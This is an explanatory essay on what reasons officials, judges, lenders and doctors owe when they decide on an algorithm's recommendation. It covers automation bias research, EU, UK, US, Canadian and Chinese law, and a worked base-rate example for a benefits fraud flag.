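# Giving Reasons for Decisions Made on Algorithmic Advice

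## What it means to owe reasons for a decision that a system recommended

Public officials, doctors, judges, recruiters and loan officers now make many of their decisions after reading a computer system's output, which may be a score, a rank, a flag, a classification or a proposed action. The output is a recommendation if a person sees it before deciding, however it is labelled in the software. The person with formal authority over the case is still the decision-maker, and has to answer when somebody asks why a patient went home or why a payment stopped, even if they only agreed with the recommendation. The subject here is what that answer has to contain.

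### A flag on a benefits claim

In a hypothetical case, a benefits officer at a public agency that pays income support opens the file of a man who cleans offices for several employers and whose pay changes from month to month. A flag at the top of the screen marks his claim as probably wrong. The file also holds his application, his payslips and the wages his employers reported to the tax authority. He declared less for last month than they reported. The officer can stop his payment today, but if the claim is sound, he may miss his rent. If she lets the payment continue and he has been hiding wages, the agency loses money and he runs up a debt he will struggle to repay.

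The flag came from a system that a software company built and sold to the agency. The company is the developer, the organisation that builds or supplies the system. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use and employs or directs the decision-maker. Sometimes the same organisation is both developer and deployer.

Systems like this one usually learn from past cases. The developer starts with records of old claims, which list facts about each claim (declared income, number of employers, changes of address) and whether staff eventually marked it correct or wrong. A training program weighs those facts, compares its output with the results staff entered, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, repeating this many times. This produces a formula, which engineers call a model, that scores how closely a new claim resembles old ones that staff marked as wrong. Somebody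 then picks a cut-off score, and the system flags every claim above it.

The flag means that the man's claim resembles earlier claims that staff marked as wrong. Nobody has yet looked into whether he hid wages. If earlier staff were too quick to mark claims as wrong when pay was irregular, the model will be too quick to flag new ones. Somebody also had to decide whether "wrong" in the records meant fraud, an honest mistake, or any overpayment. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) makes the general point that a system has often turned a person's need into a predicted cost, or their merit into a score, before anyone decides anything, and that these translations involve value judgments about what to measure.

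Other systems raise flags based on rules that staff wrote by hand. A chatbot built on a large language model learns from large amounts of text and gives a written answer instead of a score.

### Explaining the flag and justifying the decision

The case contains four things that people easily run together:

- The output is the flag.
- The decision is what the officer does about the payment.
- An explanation of the output is an account of how the flag came about, for instance that the gap between declared and reported wages contributed most to the score.
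- A justification of the decision is an account of why it was right, or reasonable, on the facts and rules that applied, for instance that the man earned wages he did not declare and that the rules let the agency stop payment for that.

Suppose the screen accurately lists the wage gap as the main factor behind the flag. But one employer paid late, so wages from the month before appeared in last month's report. The agency's rules count wages in the month when the claimant earned them, and the payslips in the file show what happened. If the officer stops the payment, her decision is unjustified even though the flag is well explained, and a more detailed explanation of the model would not justify it.

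The same flag could come with no explanation, from a developer who will not disclose how the model works. The officer could still telephone the employers and learn that the man has a regular second job with one of them that he never declared. She could then check the rule, put the facts to him, get no answer and stop the payment. She would have a full justification without knowing why the flag appeared. The flag and the decision can also occur without each other, since the flag exists whether or not she opens the file, and she could stop payment on a claim that the system never flagged.

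The case is more awkward if the officer stops the payment because of the flag, without looking at anything else, and it later turns out that the man did hide wages. The facts and the rule support her decision, but she did not know the facts when she made it. If she adds them to the file afterwards, she will correctly explain why the decision was right but misstate how she reached it.

Writers disagree about how to describe that note. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, says a justification tells us why a decision is good but need not describe the process behind it. By that definition, the late note is a good justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as part of justification, which also gives an account of why the decision is right and just, and calls the two together reason-giving. By that definition, the note is incomplete. The second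 usage is probably the better guide for an official who owes reasons, because a claimant who asks for the official's reasons is asking for the ones the official had.

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) draws the same line using a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a result) and the context of justification (how they defend it). People expect a judge to give the facts, the legal provisions and an argument that connects them, not to report which neurons fired or where the judge's mind wandered during the hearing. Górski complains that technical explanations of credit scores often describe only how the score was produced, as a report on the judge's neurons would.

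Explanations of the output are still useful. According to *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), a good explanation should let an observer find out what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the result, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. An officer who learns that the system flagged a case because of the wage gap knows which papers to read first. But she should treat the explanation as tentative. Górski points out that methods for explaining complex models are not always faithful to the model, and that a general account can mislead about a single case. For example, income may carry the most weight across all applications while another factor decided this one.

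### Follow, depart or pass the case on

The officer can follow the recommendation and stop the payment, depart from it and let the payment run, or pass the case on to a senior colleague or a fraud team. Following means deciding as the system recommended, whether or not she examined the claim herself. An officer who spent an hour on the payslips and one who accepted the recommendation immediately have both followed it, and the payment record looks the same.

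An officer who passes the case to a colleague doesn't entirely avoid deciding, since somebody still has to settle what happens to the payment in the meantime. The colleague also receives a file that now contains both a flag and the officer's referral. If the officer referred the case only because of the flag, the file appears to contain two grounds for suspicion when it contains one.

Departing from the recommendation obviously seems to need a reason. The officer sets her own judgment against a system that her employer paid for, and if the man turns out to have hidden wages, people will ask why she ignored the warning. Following the recommendation feels different because the screen already appears to give a reason, one based on far more claims than she will ever see. Some workplaces turn this difference into a one-sided reason rule, which requires reasons for departing but not for following.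 The wish to protect oneself also favors following. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but still preferred to use them because the tools reduced the personal and professional risk of making a decision.

None of this changes the claimant's position. He loses the same money, and the rule requires the same facts, whether the officer thought of stopping the payment herself or a flag prompted her. Górski compares the system's recommendation to expert evidence. An expert's opinion does not bind a Polish court, though courts rarely depart from one. Still, a court cannot justify its judgment merely by noting that an expert has settled the matter.

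Jovchevski and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an inadequate reason. A loan officer thinks a small-business applicant is likely creditworthy, though he isn't confident. The scoring system labels the applicant high-risk, but he knows that its data include too few people with the irregular income typical of gig work, which this applicant has. He follows the label anyway and records as his reason that the system has generally been accurate in his experience. That reason would apply equally well to any application he handles, and it omits the one thing he knew that counted against relying on the score here. Górski describes a similar failure in a number of real Dutch childcare benefits cases, where opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discriminatory treatment of families and officials relied on the results because the "computer said so".

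Jovchevski and colleagues allow that deferring to a system can be rational when the system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task that people cannot check, or could check only by spending an unreasonable amount of time. The benefits claim is not such a task, because a person can check it against the payslips in the file.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without looking for contrary evidence, or despite having it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it similarly and adds that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms. In the weak form, which they associate with negligence, a person does not consult contrary evidence that was within reach, as when an officer stops the payment without opening the payslips. In the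 strong form, a person considers the evidence and follows the system anyway. An officer who reads the payslips, sees that late wages account for the gap and still stops the payment has given the flag too much weight. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call an error automation bias if an unreasonable workload made checking impossible.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. It distinguishes errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong output without checking it, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no output prompted them. Errors of omission are easy to forget in a benefits office, where an officer who reads only flagged claims will not find the wrong ones that the system missed.

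Some of the effects in the review are large. In one study of 27 radiologists reading mammograms, wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of the most experienced group from about 82% to 46%, and that of the least experienced from about 80% to 20%. Explanations did not reliably help. They often made a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate, and sometimes they strengthened misplaced trust. Spending more effort on verification did help. A few studies, however, found no automation bias. In one of these, on ending teachers' contracts, participants acted on low scores more readily when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name, which suggests that people also accept advice selectively, when it fits a prejudice. Only three of the 35 studies come from public administration.

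*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the officer's work. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people with SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be correct, so the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100% across participants.

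Caseworkers who received suggestions got about 70% of questions right on average, compared with 49% for those who worked unaided. On the 35 questions that sometimes carried a wrong suggestion, unaided caseworkers got 38% right. A wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points, and a correct one raised it to 73%. On easy questions, which most people answered correctly on their own, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds, though that figure is rough because only four of the 35 were easy. Caseworkers could hardly tell a good chatbot from a bad one; the correlation between perceived and actual chatbot accuracy was 0.04. They also failed to follow some correct suggestions, answering only 65% of the hard questions correctly even when the chatbot was always right.

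These caseworkers advise applicants and do not rule on claims. The researchers also asked them not to use other tools, such as a search engine, so any contrary evidence had to come from what they already knew. An officer who has the payslips might do better if she reads them.

She also cannot meet her duty simply by distrusting the system. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child-protection referrals in Northampton County, in which supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for lower-risk cases, and reduced later maltreatment referrals. A supervisor who ignored such a score out of general suspicion would also owe an explanation.

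### Who asks, and what they want to know

Accountability means having to answer to someone for a decision and facing consequences if the answer is inadequate. Whether an answer is adequate depends a good deal on who is asking. Górski points out that no single explanation of credit scoring serves developers, auditors, oversight boards and clients, because they have different needs and background knowledge.

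The man whose payment stopped wants to know which facts and rule the agency relied on, and what evidence he could give to change the result. If the officer tells him that an employer reported higher earnings for last month than he declared, he can use his payslip to dispute the figure. A table of model weights would not help him do this. Ji observes that studies of human oversight usually focus on the professional who operates the system, when it also matters whether the person subject to the judgment has the chance to understand and question it. Gosciak and colleagues, for instance, measured caseworkers' accuracy and acknowledge that they did not measure outcomes for clients.

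The officer's superior will ask whether she opened the file, whether she had the authority to stop the payment, and whether she treated this claim as her colleagues treat similar ones. A court will ask whether the law allowed the agency to stop the payment on the evidence it had. If that evidence was insufficient, even a flawless explanation of the model cannot make up for it.

An investigator, such as an auditor or an ombudsman, often arrives after a run of complaints and looks beyond the single claim. The investigator asks why the system flagged so many people with irregular pay, which records the developer trained the model on, who chose the cut-off, and whether anyone at the agency noticed the pattern. The explanation of the output matters most here, and the officer can supply very little of it. The developer may be the only one who knows how the model weighs income, while the agency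 knows what it told its staff to do with a flag. Górski notes that when several organisations share the work, each may be unaware of how the system behaves outside its own part, because of technical problems, poor communication or trade secrecy. Who can answer these questions is a separate matter from who bears which kind of responsibility. The officer can truthfully tell the investigator that she does not know how the model works, but that reply does not help the claimant, who asked why she stopped his payment.

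## Finding out who is owed an explanation, and under which law

A claimant whose payment stopped may have a legal right to know why, but the source of that right depends on the country and the kind of decision. Some laws apply because a machine took part, while others apply because somebody lost a benefit, a loan or their liberty, regardless of whether a flag, a colleague or a hunch prompted the decision. An officer who looks only for laws about algorithms will miss those that apply because of the loss.

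Five questions, taken in this order, usually lead to the right rule:

1. Did a person decide, or did someone only pass on the system's output?
2. Whom does the decision affect, and how seriously?
3. Which law covers this kind of decision in this place?
4. What does that law require somebody to say?
5. Who has to say it, and to whom?

The question of whether a person decided comes first because some laws apply only if nobody did. It is also the hardest to answer.

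### Whether a person decided

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

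An organisation could try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve each output and claiming that the employee decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited this option in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit information. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose the factors and their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

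That last argument failed in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA. The judges considered three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. They read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Everyone accepted that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. On the third condition, the referring German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The score was therefore itself a decision, at least where the lender "draws strongly" on it.

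The judges also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might have to explain the scoring to her, but it generally would not have the information to do so.

The court did not need to make a finding about how the bank's employees worked, because it placed the automated decision earlier, at SCHUFA. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* nevertheless takes the ruling to cover lenders whose staff are involved but follow the score almost every time. That reading is fair but leaves the boundary vague. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the result depends on a factual finding about how strongly lenders relied on the score. A bank that refuses nearly every low scorer is probably covered, but one that refuses 60% of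 them may not be. Even if employees almost always agree with the score, that does not prove that they relied on it, since employees who checked every file carefully would still agree with a very accurate score nearly all the time.

The reasoning may not carry over to the benefits flag. If officers stop the payment on almost every flagged claim, the flag determines the outcome as SCHUFA's score did. But the argument about a gap assumed that one organisation scored people and another acted on the score. An agency that runs the system itself can't so easily say that somebody else has the information. A supervisor whose officers almost never depart from the flag should probably assume that Article 22 applies despite this difference.

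An American court had to determine who had made a decision, with no statute on automated decisions to guide it. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. In March 2025, two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office set up to cut federal spending, came to the NEH to look for grants to cancel. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants that NEH staff had not linked to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He asked whether each grant related "at all to DEI" and requested a yes or no with a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI or know how ChatGPT interpreted it, and neither man read the grant applications.

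ChatGPT's answer was yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, and for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany. Fox copied the answers into the lists of grants to cancel. More than 1,400 grants ended in early April.

In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) ruled the grant terminations unlawful. The government's lawyers had suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the classifications. She rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. The government also could not identify a single grant that Fox had kept after reading ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) quotes the opinion as calling the classifications "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

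An organisation that adopts an output wholesale has to answer for it as if its own staff had written it. That seems right, and it fits SCHUFA better than it may appear to. In both SCHUFA and McMahon, the court stopped an organisation from shifting responsibility elsewhere. The CJEU treated the output as a decision so that the company behind the score could not avoid explaining it, and the court in McMahon treated the output as the officials' own so that they could not disown it.

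The NEH termination letters carried the name of Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, but DOGE staff drafted them, typed his signature and sent them. McDonald did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT, and when lawyers later showed him some of the rationales, he agreed that they did not make sense. Before the letters went out, he had asked Fox to spare any grant whose rationale showed no DEI component, but he had also written "it's your decision", and Fox and his colleague rejected the request. McMahon concluded that DOGE had made the decisions and that Congress had given it no authority to make them. McDonald had formal authority over the grants, but he could not have told a grantee who asked for reasons how DOGE had chosen which ones to terminate.

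### Whom the decision affects

The GDPR protects individuals, so a company refused a loan has no rights under Article 22. American credit law also covers business applicants. A recruiter who rejects a candidate on a system's advice may owe the candidate an explanation but owe nothing to the candidate's family, who are also worse off. In the benefits case, the man is clearly the person affected, and losing his income support is clearly a significant effect.

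The threshold for significance can be lower than officials expect. The second important CJEU case on scoring began with a mobile phone contract that would have cost ten euros a month.

### What European data protection law requires

The GDPR puts its duties on the "controller", the organisation that determines why and how personal data are processed. The controller is often the deployer, but in SCHUFA it was also the company that produced the score. Articles 13 and 14 require a controller that takes automated decisions to tell people so and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15(1)(h) lets a person ask for the same information.

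For years lawyers disagreed about whether those words amounted to a right to an explanation. The CJEU had an opportunity to settle the question in the case about the phone contract. An operator refused a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not be trusted to pay. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her information, including a score, that made her credit standing look very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

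A court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company should have disclosed. The expert's list was long:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company gave CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of other scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company was telling the truth.

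In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a person in CK's position has a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data concisely and in a way that is easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not use either one. The explanation is meant to let her state her view and contest the decision, which she can't do without understanding the reasons for it.

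The judgment also suggests that a controller can meet the standard by telling the person how far different data about them would have changed the result. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* sets a similar test for a good explanation. The benefits agency could probably meet it in two sentences, by telling the man that the system flagged his claim mainly because his declared and reported wages differed, and that it would not have done so if they had matched. Both statements must be true of the system. A simple account that misdescribes the scoring fails because of the word "actually". A controller that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

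All this concerns decisions that count as automated. If the officer opened the payslips and considered them before stopping the payment, Article 22 probably does not apply. Under Article 15(1)(h), a controller must give information about the logic "at least" in the cases that Article 22 covers, so it is arguable that a controller sometimes owes it in other cases too. The two CJEU rulings do not settle that question. The man can still ask for a copy of his personal data, which should include the flag.

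He may do better under ordinary administrative law. In Germany, for example, section 35 of Book X of the Social Code requires a benefits authority to give reasons with a written decision, including the main facts and legal grounds on which it based the decision. The duty is the same whether or not a system flagged the claim, and the reasons given must be the ones the authority actually had.

### The AI Act and its new dates

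The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to the officer's situation because it covers recommendations that a person follows. Its most demanding rules apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these systems, including those used for credit scoring, recruitment, public authorities' decisions on benefits, and helping judges apply the law.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

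Article 86 entitles a person to ask for an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a listed system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The word "solely" does not appear in the article, so the duty can arise whether an officer examined the claim before following the system's flag or followed it without looking.

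This answer has to cover both the flag and the decision. The agency might write that a system flagged the claim because of a wage gap, and that an officer then compared the payslips with the employers' reports and found wages the man had not declared. If the officer had no reason beyond the flag, an honest answer would reveal that. Article 86 fits less well if the officer departed from the recommendation, for instance by stopping the payment after the system had cleared the claim. It is doubtful that she then acted "on the basis of" the output, although the man might well want to know that the system had found nothing wrong. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

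All three articles originally had the same starting date, 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The dates work out differently for each article:

- **Article 14** belongs to the part of the Act that the Omnibus postponed. It applies from December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws.
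- **Article 26** belongs to the same part and follows the same dates, so the benefits agency has until December 2027.
- **Article 86** is in a separate chapter that includes remedies. Read literally, it appears to have kept the date of August 2026.

It is unclear how much the early date for Article 86 helps claimants, because the right covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. An agency asked for an explanation today would probably argue that no system yet counts as high-risk. It might win, but that would only delay its duty to explain.

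### The gap in the United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and has since relaxed this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. UK law now generally permits solely automated decisions if the controller puts safeguards in place, whereas EU law prohibits them unless an exception applies. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

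Under Article 22C, the controller must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply only to significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement" (Article 22A). Anyone assessing whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Article 22D allows the government to make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

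This leaves a gap for claimants whose cases are reviewed badly. Suppose one officer clicks "stop payment" without opening the file, while another reads the payslips quickly, misunderstands them and does the same. The first claimant can demand the safeguards in Article 22C. The second probably can't, because a person was involved, even though he lost the same money after the same flag and may have a better case on the facts. The agency is also the first to judge whether its own officer's involvement was meaningful, and the claimant can't see how the officer worked. SCHUFA might help the second claimant, but it was decided after Brexit, so British courts may consider it without having to follow it.

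Other British law fills some of the gap. Claimants can ask for written reasons for most benefit decisions that carry a right of appeal. The common law has no general duty to give reasons, but courts impose one where fairness requires it, as the House of Lords did in *Doody* (1993) for prisoners serving life sentences. Public bodies must also make reasonable inquiries before they decide (the Tameside duty). None of these rules is about algorithms, and an agency could comply with some of them without mentioning the flag.

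Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making has a different trigger. According to Mondaq's summary, it covers systems that make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. A department must give notice before such a system makes or assists a decision, explain afterwards how and why the decision was made, and document it. These duties therefore apply even when an officer carefully considers the system's advice. The Directive's weakness is that it is government policy, not legislation, though a court may consider a department's failure to follow it when judging whether a decision was reasonable.

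### Credit, sentencing and federal agencies in the United States

US federal law gives people no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. Older federal laws require explanations for particular kinds of decision, and states have begun to add their own requirements, including Colorado's 2026 rules.

The clearest federal duty concerns credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons. A lender may not only cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. It therefore cannot lawfully answer "The system scored you too low", whether a computer issued the refusal or a loan officer agreed with it.

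Under the official commentary on Regulation B, if a lender relied on a scoring system, the reasons it gives must be factors that the system actually scored, and it may not leave out a principal one because it sounds odd. "Age of automobile" is a proper reason if the system used it, even if the applicant cannot see why it matters. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice may say "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short, which is a less detailed explanation than the applicant in *Dun & Bradstreet* could expect.

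Jovchevski and colleagues describe a loan officer who followed a high-risk label because the system was usually accurate. He would have nothing to put in such a notice until he asked the developer which factors lowered the score. If the developer could not tell him, the lender could not lawfully use the system to refuse people. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, took that position in a 2022 circular on complex algorithms. The Bureau has since withdrawn much of its guidance, but withdrawing a circular would not change the statute or the regulation it interprets. The Bureau's November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B dealt with discrimination and special credit programmes and would leave the notice requirements unchanged.

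In sentencing, the defendant is owed reasons, and the leading case is *State v. Loomis* (2016) from the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges, and the report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The scores were high on every scale, and the judge mentioned them when he sent Loomis to prison. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, partly because the company that made COMPAS would not disclose how it weighed the factors.

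The court ruled against him, noting that he could check the answers and public records that went into the scores, even though he could not see the weights. But it barred judges from using such scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. The report must also warn the judge, among other things, that the scores describe groups of offenders and can't single out a particular high-risk individual, and that some studies had raised questions about whether such tools disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher risk.

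Loomis therefore got a justification of his sentence without a full explanation of his score. It is unclear how much this safeguard protects defendants. Almost every file includes the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's record, so a judge who relied heavily on the score can still cite them as reasons. The judge in Loomis's case said afterwards that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, but nobody could test that claim. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

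Federal agencies have a broader duty under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside decisions that an agency has not reasonably explained. The Act was important in the NEH case, though not in the final ruling. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the terminations, but none showed how the grants were chosen. McMahon ordered the government to add to the record, on the ground that a court must review the reasons an agency had at the time and can't accept ones it constructs later. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which, together with the testimony, revealed the use of ChatGPT.

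The final judgment rests on freedom of speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of authority. The judge did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the case does not establish that an agency must tell people whenever it uses a chatbot. The case does show what can happen when an agency conceals its reasons and then has to produce them. The letters to grantees gave general grounds such as the President's agenda, so a museum could not learn from its letter that ChatGPT had found the word "inclusive" in its description. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports that the judge permanently blocked the government from enforcing the terminations.

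Ascher concludes from the case that agencies should use language models only as far as accountable officials can meaningfully review and validate the work. The court didn't lay down that rule, but an official who follows it will at least have an answer when a court asks for the record.

### What a doctor tells a patient

A doctor owes the patient information for a different reason than the benefits officer does. The patient has to decide whether to accept the treatment, so the explanation has to come before that decision.

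*The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* (Zhang, 2026) describes the duty of medical staff to explain under Chinese law. Article 1219 of the Civil Code requires them to explain the patient's condition and the treatment. Before surgery, or before special examinations or treatments, they must also explain the risks and alternatives and obtain the patient's explicit consent. Chinese law judges treatment by what a reasonable physician would have done, but it judges disclosure by whether the patient received the information that mattered to their choice. UK law has used a similar test since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015).

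A Chinese case from 1999 shows that a hospital can meet the standard for treatment but not the standard for disclosure. A patient's eyelid drooped after surgeons removed a lipoma, a benign fatty lump. The hospital had diagnosed and treated the patient properly, but its record of the discussion before the operation did not clearly mention the risk of rupturing the muscle that lifts the eyelid. The court found that the hospital had wronged the patient, who had lost the chance to decide against surgery. A doctor who follows excellent advice from a system could likewise fail to explain a risk to the patient.

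Article 1219 does not expressly require a doctor to say why she adopted or rejected a system's advice. Zhang argues that AI widens the duty to inform, and describes two ways doctors may respond badly. Some will disclose every conceivable risk to protect themselves, which frightens patients and turns consent into a formality. Others will speak only about their own judgment and distance themselves from the system's part in the care.

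The existing duties probably answer most of the question. If a system recommends surgery and the doctor prefers medication, the doctor should usually tell the patient that surgery is an alternative and explain why she advises against it. If she agrees with the system, she still has to give medical reasons, because saying "the software recommends it" doesn't inform the patient about the risks of the operation.

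It is less clear whether the doctor must also mention the system. She probably should if its involvement would affect the patient's choice, for instance because it has performed poorly on patients of the same age, or because she has no other basis for her advice. If the patient asks, she should certainly answer. Zhang describes an Australian standard, known as Rogers, that supports both conclusions by requiring a doctor to volunteer what an average patient would want to know and to respond to what a particular patient cares about. In an emergency where neither the patient nor close relatives can give a view, Chinese law lets the doctor act at once with approval from the person in charge of the hospital.

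### The regimes compared

The table assumes a person who followed the recommendation without examining anything else, since that is where the regimes differ most.

| Regime | Does the duty arise when a human simply follows? | Who owes it? | What would satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Yes, if the output plays a determining role, as in SCHUFA | The controller, which may be the company that produced the score | A concise account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
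| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, though its effect before December 2027 is doubtful | The deployer | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, if the human involvement was not meaningful | The controller | Information about the decision, and a chance to make representations, involve a human and contest it |
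| Canada's federal Directive | Yes, and also when the human examined the case | The federal department | Notice beforehand, and an explanation of how and why the decision came about |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Yes, for any refusal of credit | The lender | The specific principal reasons; a low score is not one |
| *State v. Loomis* (Wisconsin) | Yes | The sentencing judge | Factors other than the score that independently support the sentence |
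| US Administrative Procedure Act | Yes, for agency decisions that courts can review | The federal agency | The reasons and materials that the agency relied on at the time |
| Chinese Civil Code, Article 1219 | Yes, before treatment | Medical staff | The condition and treatment, with risks and alternatives for surgery and special procedures |

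## Judging whether a recommendation is a sufficient reason

Most laws that require reasons for decisions specify who must give them and to whom, but not which reasons are sufficient. A few, such as American credit law, rule out giving only a score. Elsewhere, a decision-maker who followed a system can try answering "the system recommended it". Sometimes that is sufficient, just as a nurse who reads a fever off a thermometer doesn't need to explain how the thermometer works.

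Spelled out in full, the answer is an argument with four premises:

1. The system is reliable.
2. It is reliable for cases like this one.
3. Nothing known about this case defeats the recommendation.
4. The decision is of a kind where the decision-maker may defer.

If all four hold, she has a good reason to follow the recommendation without working out the case herself. If one fails, the recommendation may still be useful evidence, but she needs other grounds for her decision. The loan officer described by Jovchevski and colleagues could point only to the system's general reliability, because he knew that its data included too few applicants like this one.

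### How often a flag is right

Suppose the benefits agency checks 10,000 claims thoroughly and finds that 200 are wrong. The system had flagged 160 of those and 490 of the correct claims.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| All | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The system classified a claim correctly if it flagged a wrong claim or did not flag a correct one. It did so for 160 + 9,310 = 9,470 claims, or 94.7%, and the developer could truthfully advertise that figure. But an officer looking at a flag needs to know what share of flagged claims are wrong. That share is 160 out of 650, or 24.6%, so about three in four flagged claimants have a correct claim.

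The figures differ so much because wrong claims are rare. The system flags 80% of wrong claims and only 5% of correct ones, but there are 49 times as many correct claims, so most of its flags fall on correct claims. A system that never flagged anything would classify 98% of these claims correctly but catch none of the wrong ones.

So it isn't enough to call the system reliable without saying what it is reliable at. It is reliable about the claims it doesn't flag, since only 40 of those 9,350 are wrong. A flag is weak evidence that a particular claim is wrong. It raises the chance from 2% to about 25%, which is a good reason to open the file but not to stop somebody's income. An agency that investigates only flagged claims could still work out the 24.6%, but not the 94.7%, because it would not know about the 40 wrong claims that the system missed.

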